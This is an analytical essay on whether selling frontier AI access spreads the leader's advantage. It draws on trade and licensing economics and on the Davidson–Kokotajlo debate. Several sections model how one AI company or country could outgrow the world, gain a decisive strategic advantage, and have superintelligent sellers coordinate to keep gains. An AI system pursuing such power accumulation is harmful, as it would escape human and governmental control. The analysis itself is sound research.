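# Whether selling frontier AI services spreads the leader's advantage to its customers

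## What is sold, and what it would mean for a lead to spread

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. A few companies make these models, and most sell access to them while keeping the models themselves. Businesses, governments and individuals pay by the month or by the amount of text processed. The models can write code, analyse documents and carry out longer office tasks with little supervision.

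Researchers who study how AI will shift wealth and power disagree about the effect of selling frontier AI services. If the leading company or country sells its best capability to anyone who can pay, its advantage may pass to its customers, or their money may fund an even larger advantage for the leader. A good part of the disagreement arises because people use "sale" for quite different contracts and "advantage" for quite different goods.

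### What the customer gets and what the seller keeps

The contracts differ mainly in who holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without involving its maker.

A chat subscription lets a customer type requests into the seller's website or app and read the answers. The customer owns whatever they make with those answers. The seller keeps the model's weights and the computers, and can change the model, limit its use or retire it.

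API (application programming interface) access lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, describes a service that accepts text and images, returns up to 128,000 tokens of text at a time, and charges by the token. A token is a fragment of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. A firm can build its own product on this access or run thousands of requests overnight unattended, but it learns very little about how the model was made. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5 in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The seller, however, can see a good deal of what the customer does. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this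 class for 30 days to look for misuse and says it will not train on it, according to the trade publication VKTR.

Larger customers may also get the seller's engineers on site. OpenAI's sales page for businesses, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, says that most AI systems require a firm to prepare its data, redesign its workflows and build custom integrations before it sees any value. OpenAI claims that Astra removes the need for this work, but the list fairly describes what visiting engineers do. They teach the customer how to use a model in its particular business and learn something about that business themselves, but the model's weights stay with the seller.

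A government, a bank or a hospital may want the model to run in a data centre inside its own country. This puts the data under local law and the machines within reach of local police. It does not necessarily put the model under local control, because the seller or its cloud partner can still operate the machines, hold the keys to the weights and supply the updates. Two contracts that promise "local hosting" can therefore leave the customer in very different positions in a dispute.

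A copy of the weights is the only form of access a developer cannot take back. Its holder can run the model for as long as the hardware lasts, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Even then, the developer keeps the training data, methods and staff it needs to build the next model.

In late 2026, vendors sell access to the strongest models but almost never the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), compiled from the vendors' own price pages, lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, none of which can be downloaded. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launched at $2 and $10, prices due to double in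 December, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. Anthropic also sells Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its vetting. Such restrictions can be short-lived. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic took less than three months to go from letting a handful of organisations use a model of this class to selling a safeguarded version to the public. Competition among the sellers is strong. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it, and Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic releasing cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other in September. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report, counted twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks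 to 18 November.

### Four things a sale may pass on

A sale can pass on the use of a capability, the profit from it, the ability to make it, and power over others. These often don't move together, though people tend to speak of an advantage "spreading" as if they did.

Suppose a German machine-tool manufacturer rents a US model through an API. Its engineers use the model to write control software, check designs and answer customers' technical questions, and each engineer gets more work done. Germany has gained the use of the capability and some of the profit from it. If the firm would have paid three million euros a year for a service that costs it one million, it is two million better off, and its customers may get part of that through lower prices.

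The customer can keep the finished designs, working code and many answers it has obtained, but it has not gained the ability to make the model. It has neither the weights nor an account of how they were trained. If the service stopped tomorrow, last year's products would still sell, but work on the next product would slow to roughly its pace before the customer bought the service.

The manufacturer gains an edge over an Italian competitor that does without AI, but it also comes to depend on a supplier that answers to a foreign government. In June 2026, about a week after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to them, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reported. Customers that had built their processes on the new models learnt that the US government could cut off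 their access, although Anthropic was selling successors by the autumn.

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) contains a more extreme version of the German case. Davidson imagines US AI systems far beyond human ability that instruct German workers in how to build new kinds of robots with the factories and machines they already have. The robots, and the plants that can build more of them, would be in Germany, while the ability to make the AI would stay in the United States. Whether the lead spreads therefore depends on which ability is meant, since a customer may come to own industries that the model made possible without ever learning to build the model.

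"Diffusion", the usual word for the spread of a technology, is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean the spread of the technology's use or of the ability to make it. Nearly every country uses jet airliners, for example, but very few can build them. Figures on how many firms use AI measure the spread of use, and are almost no help in estimating how many firms could train a frontier model.

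### Why relative position matters

Customers buy because they expect to be better off, and usually they are right, but they can be better off without catching up with the seller. Suppose the seller's economy produces 100 units a year and the customer's produces 50, and trade between them adds 12 units in all. Both grow richer under any split that gives each of them something, but the ratio of their outputs depends on the split. If each takes 6, the seller ends at 106 and the customer at 56, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.89. If the seller takes 8 and the customer 4, the ratio stays at 2. If the seller takes 10 and the customer 2, it rises to about 2.12. In general, the ratio rises only when the seller's gain divided by the customer's gain exceeds the starting ratio, so an even split helps the smaller economy catch up.

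For most purposes the ratio matters little. A hospital that diagnoses more patients correctly has no reason to mind that its supplier did even better. Relative position matters in contests, such as competition for market share, hard bargaining, war, and the race to build the next model. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Forethought), even if it never tries to do so.

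Wealth and AI capability are also different measures, and a sale can move them in opposite directions. A lead in AI is the gap between the leader and one particular follower, measured in months or in points on a capability index. The gap can shrink in months while it holds steady or grows slightly in points. Suppose the follower is ten points behind and gains ten points a year. It will reach the leader's present level in twelve months. If progress everywhere doubles in speed, the follower will need only six months to gain the same ten points.

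The answer may also depend on who is buying. Ordinary firms, such as the machine-tool maker, are not trying to build frontier models, so they can gain income from the leader and, through Davidson's robots, perhaps industry. Allied states buy for their ministries and armed forces as well as their economies. They worry more than firms do about who can withdraw the service, and a leading country may not count their gains as its own loss if it thinks of the alliance as one side. Rival developers can use a competitor's model to speed up their own engineering, and they can train on its answers, which is called distillation. Selling them only the use of a model may therefore also give them part of the ability to make one. These groups overlap. Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's, also offers Fable 5.2 to its cloud customers, according to TecAdmin.

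### How the question arose

In late 2008, before there was a market for frontier AI services, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs over whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which sells a few minor patents but keeps its main inventions to itself. It uses those inventions to make its own toolmakers more productive, round after round, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

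Hanson thought it would be hard for one AI project to get far ahead of the others. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computers to build better tools for its own work and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. A firm that refuses to sell cuts itself off from that community. He expected instead that many AI developers would have real customers, common standards and shared content, and that the whole sector might then grow very fast together.

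Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would have little to trade. Two programs with different designs store what they learn in different forms, so it is much easier for a system to improve itself than to sell the improvement to another. The system would therefore keep the improvement and any further gains that built on it. Human customers would fare worst, since nobody can install an upgrade in a brain. He doubted that very fast minds would bother to deal with humans, because explaining an idea to them would take too long and their answers would be too unreliable.

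The AI market of 2026 has the real customers Hanson described and several competing sellers. But customers buy output, and the improvements to the models stay inside the companies, much as Yudkowsky expected. He thought incompatible designs would keep them there. Secrecy is at least part of the actual reason, and it is easier to breach than incompatibility is to overcome.

Bostrom's book shifted attention to timing, arguing that the faster AI moves from human level to far beyond it, the more likely the front-runner is to finish before anyone else has begun. Hanson sharpened his objection in a conversation that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded. He said that in prehistory the first group to make an innovation could sometimes gain a decisive advantage, because other groups could neither copy it nor complement it through trade. Selling access to a model affects both conditions,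 because it encourages every customer to develop complements and gives would-be copiers something to study.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader could stay ahead by keeping its innovations private. He granted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing together, but still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more. In his simple model, each project draws on every public innovation plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations stays ahead even though the others combined invent more. Private innovations spread through leaks, through spies, and when a project sells or uses them in a way that makes them easy to copy. Kokotajlo thought a leader could avoid selling or using its innovations in this way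 for perhaps five years, because investors, a parent company or a government would cover its losses. He noted that DeepMind had never made a profit. So far, the leading companies are cutting prices to win customers instead of holding back their innovations in this way.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo identified a serious flaw in his earlier argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which also speed up its rivals, its lead in time shrinks dramatically. General progress therefore shortens a lead even without leaks. He added that refusing to sell may also shorten a lead, since a hoarder forgoes revenue and may lose to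 projects that took the money. The correction considerably weakens the case for hoarding, though less so for a leader that produces a large part of the world's progress itself.

Davidson's August 2025 essay for Forethought asked the question about countries rather than projects. He tentatively concluded that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, including through paid API access. He doubted that such an effort would come easily. Most workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so US companies would earn a great deal by selling to the people who have them, and would compete fiercely to do it. He thought the division of the gain would depend largely on the number of sellers. A single seller could keep most of it, while several might compete prices down until most of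 it went to customers such as German factories.

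## How seller and customer divide the gain, and who then grows faster

Davidson's point about the number of sellers follows from arithmetic. Suppose a year's use of a model is worth 100 to a customer and costs the seller 20 to supply. The sale creates a surplus of 80, and the price determines how much of it each side gets. A monopolist that charges 90 keeps 70 and leaves the customer 10. With that split, a leading seller less than seven times the customer's size grows faster than the customer, so its lead widens. The monopolist could in principle charge 99, but it rarely knows exactly what the service is worth to each buyer.

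A rival might enter with a weaker model that is worth 60 to the same customer and also costs 20 to run. If the rival sells it at cost, the customer can get a surplus of 40 from the rival, so the customer will pay the leader at most 60. At that price, the leader and the customer each gain 40. If the rival improves until its model is also worth 100, the leader's price falls towards 20 and nearly all of the gain of 80 goes to the customer.

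If costs are equal, the most the leader can earn on a sale is the difference between what its model and the next-best model are worth to the customer. The leader's advantage over the customer doesn't affect this limit. An AI company may be decades ahead of a steelworks in AI and still earn almost nothing from selling to it, because a second AI company is just as far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI charge identical prices for their flagship models, as one would expect of sellers with nearly equal products, but we can't tell from this how far above cost those prices are. Even equal rivals may keep some margin, because a customer that has built its software around one model will pay something to avoid switching.

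### How much innovators have kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US economy captured only about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations in the decades after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nordhaus reasoned that a cheaper way of making something must either lower prices or raise profits. He counted only the profits above a normal return to investment and risk, which economists call Schumpeterian profits, as the innovators' share.

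The 2.2% comes from two estimates. In the first year of an innovation, the innovator kept about 7% of the gain. That share then shrank by about 20% a year, as patents expired, competitors imitated the product and better products replaced it. Society's gain lasts much longer, and after ten years the innovator gets less than 1% of it.

The figure is an average over all business outside farming, and industries differ widely. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let a producer keep a large fraction. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and still concluded that innovators keep a tiny part of the social return.

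Investors have overestimated the seller's share of the gain before. Nordhaus calculated that if computing, software and telecommunications firms had been able to keep 90% of the surplus from their faster productivity growth in the late 1990s, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Based on his historical estimates of the share firms keep, the justified rise was about $400 billion.

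Sellers of AI services could keep a larger or smaller share of the gain than the average. A seller that keeps the weights and can refuse customers has more control than most patents give, and few companies can pay for a frontier training run. But leading models lose their edge in months, so a seller may start with a large share and lose it quickly. At a discount rate of 9% a year, which roughly reproduces Nordhaus's figure, a seller that kept half of the gain at first and then lost 70% of its share each year would end up with about 6% overall, compared with 50% if its share never eroded. The duration of a seller's lead over other sellers therefore matters about as much as its size.

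Keeping a small share of the gain affects a company and a country differently. A company that keeps 2.2% grows relative to its customers as long as it starts out smaller than about 2.2% of their combined size, and every AI company is far smaller than that relative to the world economy. For a country, the gains of its own users count too. Suppose the leading country produces 100, the rest of the world produces 300, and AI adds 10% to output wherever people use it. If the country keeps the service at home, its output reaches 110, and the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rises from 0.333 to 0.367. If it also sells abroad and its companies keep 2.2% of the foreign gain, the ratio ends at about 0.336. Selling therefore gives up most of the advantage the country would have gained by keeping the service at home, but leaves it very slightly further ahead than it was before AI. People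 who disagree about whether selling "spreads the advantage" are sometimes using different baselines.

The example assumes that AI raises output by the same percentage everywhere and that foreign customers gain only the use of it. The results change a good deal if customers also learn to make things that before only the leader could make.

### When the ability to make things spreads

*A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) presents a simple model with two regions. The North invents new products and is at first the only place that can make them. The South invents nothing but gradually learns to make the North's products. Northern workers earn more because the rest of the world must buy the newest products from them. If the North introduces new products at rate i and the South learns to make them at rate t, the ratio of products only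 the North can make to products both can make settles at i/t.

The example in the table assumes four Southern workers for every Northern one, equal productivity in any product whose technology a region has, and consumers who are moderately willing to switch between products (an elasticity of substitution of 2). Under these assumptions, the ratio of Northern to Southern wages is the square root of 4i/t. The total number of products is the same in every row.

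| Share of products only the North can make | Northern real wage | Southern real wage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.50 | 0.25 | 6.0 |
| 75% | 1.62 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.4 |

The North's relative position gets worse at every step. Its absolute income rises at first, because Southern workers now make cheaply what expensive Northern workers used to make, but later falls, because the North has too few products left that only it can sell. *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, finds the same pattern in a different model. The North gains from unpaid technology transfer when the South has few of the new industries, but loses once the South has many.

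API access gives customers little ability to build the AI model itself, but it may help them learn to make many other products, which would raise the rate of imitation (t). AI also raises the rate of invention (i), and if it doubles both rates, the wage ratio doesn't change. In this model, the effect on the wage ratio depends on whether AI speeds up imitation more than invention.

A country can also lose when its trading partner gets better at making the goods that the country exports. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, showed this with an invented example. The United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make either 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make either 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on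 each good, and Samuelson measures real income by the geometric mean of the quantities consumed.

Without trade, real income per head is 0.5 in the United States and 0.05 in China. With trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China only good 2, and both incomes double, to 1.0 and 0.1. Samuelson then let Chinese productivity improve in two alternative ways:

- In good 2, which China already exports, Chinese productivity quadruples. Good 2 becomes cheaper for Americans, and incomes rise to 2.0 in the United States and 0.2 in China.
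- In good 1, which the United States exports, Chinese productivity rises sixteenfold. The two countries now have the same relative costs and no reason to trade. US income falls back to 0.5, while China's again rises to 0.2.

China ends up equally well off in both cases. US income either doubles and stays at 10 times China's, or halves and falls to 2.5 times China's. Samuelson himself called the second case overdramatic, and warned that a country that reacts with trade protection may well hurt itself further.

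In his example, China gets the improvement for free, whereas an AI company charges for its service. In the bad case, total US income falls from 100 to 50 and total Chinese income rises from 100 to 200, so a payment from China to the US of between 50 and 100 would leave neither country worse off. But a single US seller has no reason to charge for the losses of other US firms, and competition with other sellers would push its price far below what would cover those losses. Davidson makes a similar point in a footnote to his essay for Forethought. When a US firm sells to a foreign one, people in the foreign country also learn about how to make the technology, and nobody pays for that. In theory, the US government could permit only sales whose price includes this benefit, though Davidson thought that would take very impressive coordination.

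### Growth that feeds on itself

In the models so far, a sale shifts incomes once, and then the economy stabilizes. Davidson asked what would happen if an economy's growth rate depended on its size.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and if two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots able to do people's mental and physical work, would change this. An economy could then turn output into more workers, who would produce still more output. AGI of this kind doesn't exist, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect it to speed up growth very much.

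His equation for an economy that starts at size Y0 is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where t is time in years and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size of the economy, so larger economies grow faster and their growth keeps accelerating. The equation reaches infinity in finite time, which no economy can do. It can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth down.

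Two economies of size 60 and 40, each growing at a rate of k times its size with k = 0.001, start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years they reach 150 and 67, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 2.25. Five years later it is 6. If the larger economy instead sells AI services to the smaller one from the start, and this raises the smaller one's k to 0.0015, both start out growing at 6%. The smaller one then reaches 100 after ten years, and the ratio stays at 1.5. The customer's k has to rise by a factor of 1.5, matching its initial disadvantage in size, just to keep the ratio from widening. If the income from these sales also raised the leader's k by a tenth, the leader would reach 176 after ten years and the ratio would rise to 1.76.

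The argument in its pure form ignores trade, which Davidson regards as a serious omission. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had the technology and the United States stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. Below that level, a threat to stop trading isn't credible, because its share of world output would shrink towards zero.

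Davidson thinks the leader might well cross that line. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if US output grew by the same factor relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The comparison is generous, since Britain started from a tiny share and took four centuries. A bloc looks more plausible, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

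No country can make everything it needs. To do so, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, has learnt over decades. Davidson concedes that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country with more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and it would recover soon if economies were doubling every year or faster. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one.

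Davidson had more trouble answering the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1 announcement, which included a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computing power on each answer. In his view, the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Robots and chips are even harder to protect, because somebody can always buy one and take it apart.

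He expects the leader's advantage to spread mostly through its own companies. AI labour and physical production are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. An AI system that can quickly design a better robot still needs a factory, metal and people to run the machines before it can build one. Since most of these are abroad, each generation of robots would tend to build the next one there too. A ban on foreign sales would cost US companies much revenue, and Chinese companies might take their customers.

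Davidson leaves open whether US companies could over time buy up the world's factories or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy. Either would weaken his argument considerably.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo replied to the essay online, and he and Davidson debated most of these points. Kokotajlo agreed that the leader would sell abroad but doubted that this would help the customers catch up.

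His main objection was that copying would be too slow. People take months or years to obtain a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, human copiers would still need about as long as before, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that goods would also travel and spread faster in such an economy, and that copying should speed up along with invention, because copiers start with clues and can use AI too.

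Davidson had assumed that German firms could rent good AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed they would have only human engineers or an AI six months out of date. Kokotajlo estimated that six months could mean a hundredfold difference in research speed during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. His estimate came from *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped to write. He called its account of the industrial side an extremely unconfident best guess. Davidson accepted that with a gap that large, Germany might well copy too slowly if it had to rely on Chinese AI. But he pointed out that competition might let German firms rent the best AI and use it to copy US products, if two US projects were closely matched or if several companies sold access to one model.

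Much of the dispute depends on how good the AI on sale is and what the seller lets customers do with it. In Krugman's terms, selling the best model raises the rate of imitation as well as the rate of invention. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best systems and sell the next best, in which case invention would speed up more than imitation. Nobody has measured either rate for AI systems that can do research and engineering without people, because these don't exist yet. Davidson relies on competition among sellers, which exists now but might not survive an intelligence explosion that one company enters first.

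Kokotajlo also thought the leader could use trade to become independent of its trading partners. It could sell drugs, software, films and consulting, then spend the income on raw materials and labour to build robots and factories, which it would keep. Once these could reproduce themselves quickly, the leader would no longer need its customers or their money. On this account, sales can make customers richer for years while also funding the leader's independence from them.

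Davidson doubted that the leader could buy everything it needed so cheaply. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months for the next AI company to catch up, and deal with it instead. This reverses the roles in the opening example, because the leader's share now depends on how long ASML would have to wait for a rival. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, pay its suppliers to switch sides or steal its data. Davidson thought that ASML already guards its data against theft and that rebuilding its machines from suppliers' parts would take many months. He conceded that ASML would have nobody to wait for if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, and called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

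Kokotajlo doubted that competition among superintelligent sellers would push prices down, because such systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep most of the gain. He compared them to the European powers after 1500, which competed with each other and still took most of the gains from trade with people who owned far more land and labour. Davidson agreed that the better the leader's AI was at strategy and persuasion, the more of the gain it could take, and that military pressure could have the same effect, as it did under colonialism. But the Europeans took much of that wealth by conquest and coercion, which makes the comparison weaker evidence about how trade alone would divide the gain. AI sellers in 2026 are undercutting each other, but people still set their prices, so this doesn't show how superintelligent sellers would behave.

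The two also disagreed about foreign-owned factories. Kokotajlo noted that European colonisers built mines, railways and factories in Africa, America and India without making those places leaders. Davidson replied that output produced in Germany counts towards German GDP and the German government can tax it, though he found the comparison chilling. His reply holds as long as the leader respects foreign governments' right to tax, which colonies lacked.

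An economy that outgrew all the others might still be unable to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to either. Davidson granted that his essay should have addressed this. He suggested that a large enough technological lead would at some point let a country disable its opponents' nuclear forces, but admitted that this was even more speculative.

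### One company against the rest of the world

An AI company would find some of this easier than a country would. It is small compared with its customers, so even a modest share of the surplus can let it grow faster than they do. Its single management can also refuse sales that would help others catch up, whereas a country's firms compete to make those sales. But the company has the disadvantage of starting with almost none of the world's factories.

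Davidson imagines a company that gets a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps because it automates its own research first and then buys most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would by then do far more cognitive work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work. To produce more than half of world output, it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and infrastructure), and would have to reach that point before rivals built equally good AI.

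Davidson put the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. The company can't buy that much. Suppose instead that it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build more of themselves, and that it has nine months before its rivals catch up. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in that time. If it doubles once a year, roughly the speed Davidson expected soon after AGI, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. He judged the outcome plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in long before the company got that far.

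He later revised the essay in the company's favour. He had used the speed at which robots could reproduce soon after AGI, but the company wouldn't need its fastest robots until its AI software had stopped improving rapidly, when rivals could first catch up in cognitive labour. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots, so he found fast doubling more plausible.

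In the discussion of the essay, Davidson described what he then thought might be the most plausible version, with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in a month at first and faster later. This scenario depends mostly on the later speed-up, because a steady doubling each month would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months. Passing $400 trillion in that time would require the stock to double about every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against a company managing it, though he found it more plausible than when he wrote the essay. All of these doubling times are guesses about machines nobody has designed, and no factory today can build a copy of itself without people.

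## Why a firm licenses technology to its competitors

Davidson and Kokotajlo both expected a leader to sell abroad. Selling technology to a direct competitor is harder to explain, but companies have long done it. Texas Instruments reportedly earned over $1.8 billion from licensing between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its net income over those years, according to *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999 working paper; final version 2003).

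A licence is permission to use a technology, usually a patented one, in return for payment. Economists have identified several reasons for a firm to grant one to a competitor. Most of these reasons also apply to AI developers, but an API customer gets much less than a licensee does, which changes some of the conclusions.

### What an innovation is worth to its owner

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) showed that the value of a cheaper way of making something depends on who is already in the market. Suppose buyers take 100 − p units of a product at price p. Many small firms make it for 55 a unit, and competition keeps the price at 55, so they sell 45 units. An inventor who finds a way to make it for 40 can charge these firms just under 15 a unit to use the method and collect about 675.

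A monopolist would earn about 506 with the old process and 900 with the new one. The invention is worth only about 394 to the monopolist, because the other 506 replaces profit it was already making.

Arrow, however, assumes that no one can enter the monopolist's market. If an outsider could get the new process instead, the monopolist would compete with the outsider at the old cost and earn only 100. Keeping the process from the outsider is therefore worth 800 to the monopolist. *Patent Licensing, Entry and the Incentive to Innovate* (Tauman and Zhao, 2017) accordingly found that the incentive to innovate is greatest in a monopolised market if an inventor can auction licences to newcomers as well as to existing firms.

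An owner deciding whether to license must also consider which of its own sales the licensee would take. An inventor that makes nothing itself has no sales to lose. An AI developer that sells to a hospital has almost none to lose, but one that sells to another AI company could lose sales to that customer.

Arrow also noted that knowledge is awkward to sell. A buyer can't judge what it's worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. API access largely avoids this problem, because a customer can test a model's answers for a few dollars without learning how to make the model.

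### A leader, a follower and a fixed fee

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The leader's cost is 40 a unit and the follower's is 55. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit given what the other produces (Cournot competition). The leader's best output is (60 − the follower's output)/2, and the follower's is (45 − the leader's output)/2. Both conditions hold when the leader makes 25 units and the follower makes 10, so the price is 65. The leader earns 625 and the follower earns 100.

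Now suppose the leader offers to license its process for a fixed fee. With the licence, the follower's cost falls to 40, the same as the leader's. Both firms make 20 units, and each earns 400 before the fee. The follower gains 300 and the leader loses 225, so any fee between 225 and 300 leaves both better off.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
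|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 25 | 10 | 65 | 625 | 100 |
| Fixed fee | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 + fee | 400 − fee |
| Royalty of 15 a unit | 25 | 10 | 65 | 775 | 100 |

The fixed-fee licence closes the gap in output entirely, but its effect on the gap in profits depends on the fee. The leader earns 6.25 times the follower's profit before the licence, and afterwards about 3.6 times if the fee is 225 or 7 times if it is 300. Even at the highest fee, the follower enters the next round of competition with the same costs as the leader.

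A larger lead makes the fixed-fee licence less attractive. The licence saves money on the units the follower already makes, but it also lowers the price. A follower that is far behind makes very few units, so there is little to save. With a cost gap of g, the two firms together earn 800 − (40/3)g + (5/9)g² without a licence and 800 with one. A licence therefore lowers their joint profit once the gap exceeds 24. At a gap of 27, the leader earns 841 and the follower 4 without a licence. With one, each would earn 400 before the fee, so the leader would need a fee of at least 441, and the follower would pay at most 396. Without a licence, the follower leaves the market at a gap of 30.

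This is a simple case of a result in *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985). The paper studies two firms that compete to develop an innovation, then may license it for a fixed fee, and finally sell their products. Owners do not license major innovations, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. If either firm would refuse to license the innovation, a firm that would refuse will obtain it. Customers can lose from such a refusal. In the example with a gap of 27, they pay 69 a unit instead of 60.

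### Charging for each unit

The leader can earn more by charging a royalty on each unit the follower makes. The license cuts the follower's production cost from 55 to 40, but with a royalty of 15, its total cost per unit is still 55, so neither firm changes its output. The leader still earns its 625 and collects another 150 in royalties, for a total of 775, compared with 700 under the highest fixed fee it could charge. The follower gains nothing at this rate, so in practice the leader would have to charge a little less. At 14 a unit, the leader earns about 758 and the follower about 114.

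*Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) explains the general principle that a fixed fee leaves both firms with the same marginal cost, while a royalty preserves the leader's cost advantage. This holds when the innovation is too small to drive the follower out of the market. A royalty can also make licensing profitable for the leader in some cases where a fixed fee can't. At a cost gap of 27, a royalty of just under 27 a unit would earn the leader about 54 more than refusing to license.

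An inventor that doesn't make the product has no cost advantage to protect. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (1986) finds that such an inventor does better with a fixed fee than a royalty, and that consumers prefer the fee too. Even a patent holder that competes with its licensees may choose a fixed fee if each firm's costs rise steeply as it produces more. In that case, a royalty is best only for small innovations, according to *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs*.

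### Tokens and weights

A price per token is much like a royalty. The customer pays each time it uses the model, so a developer that also sells products made with the model keeps a cost advantage over that customer. Selling the weights is more like charging a fixed fee. After the purchase, the buyer pays only for computing power and can use the model as heavily as the seller does. A developer that competes with its customers therefore has a reason to prefer selling API access over selling weights, even if it doesn't fear theft or misuse.

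A licensee that pays royalties learns the process and runs it in its own factory, but an API customer never receives a copy of the model. Even a chat subscription, which has a fixed monthly price up to some usage limit, transfers none of the ability to make a model. A seller can choose the form of payment separately from how much technology to transfer, although fixed fees usually go with full transfer in the licensing papers.

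A patent owner can also collect royalties at almost no cost, whereas an AI developer needs chips to answer every request. If the developer is short of chips, each new customer takes capacity away from other customers or from its own research. A developer that cared only about profit might then earn more by selling a copy of the weights to a buyer with its own data centre.

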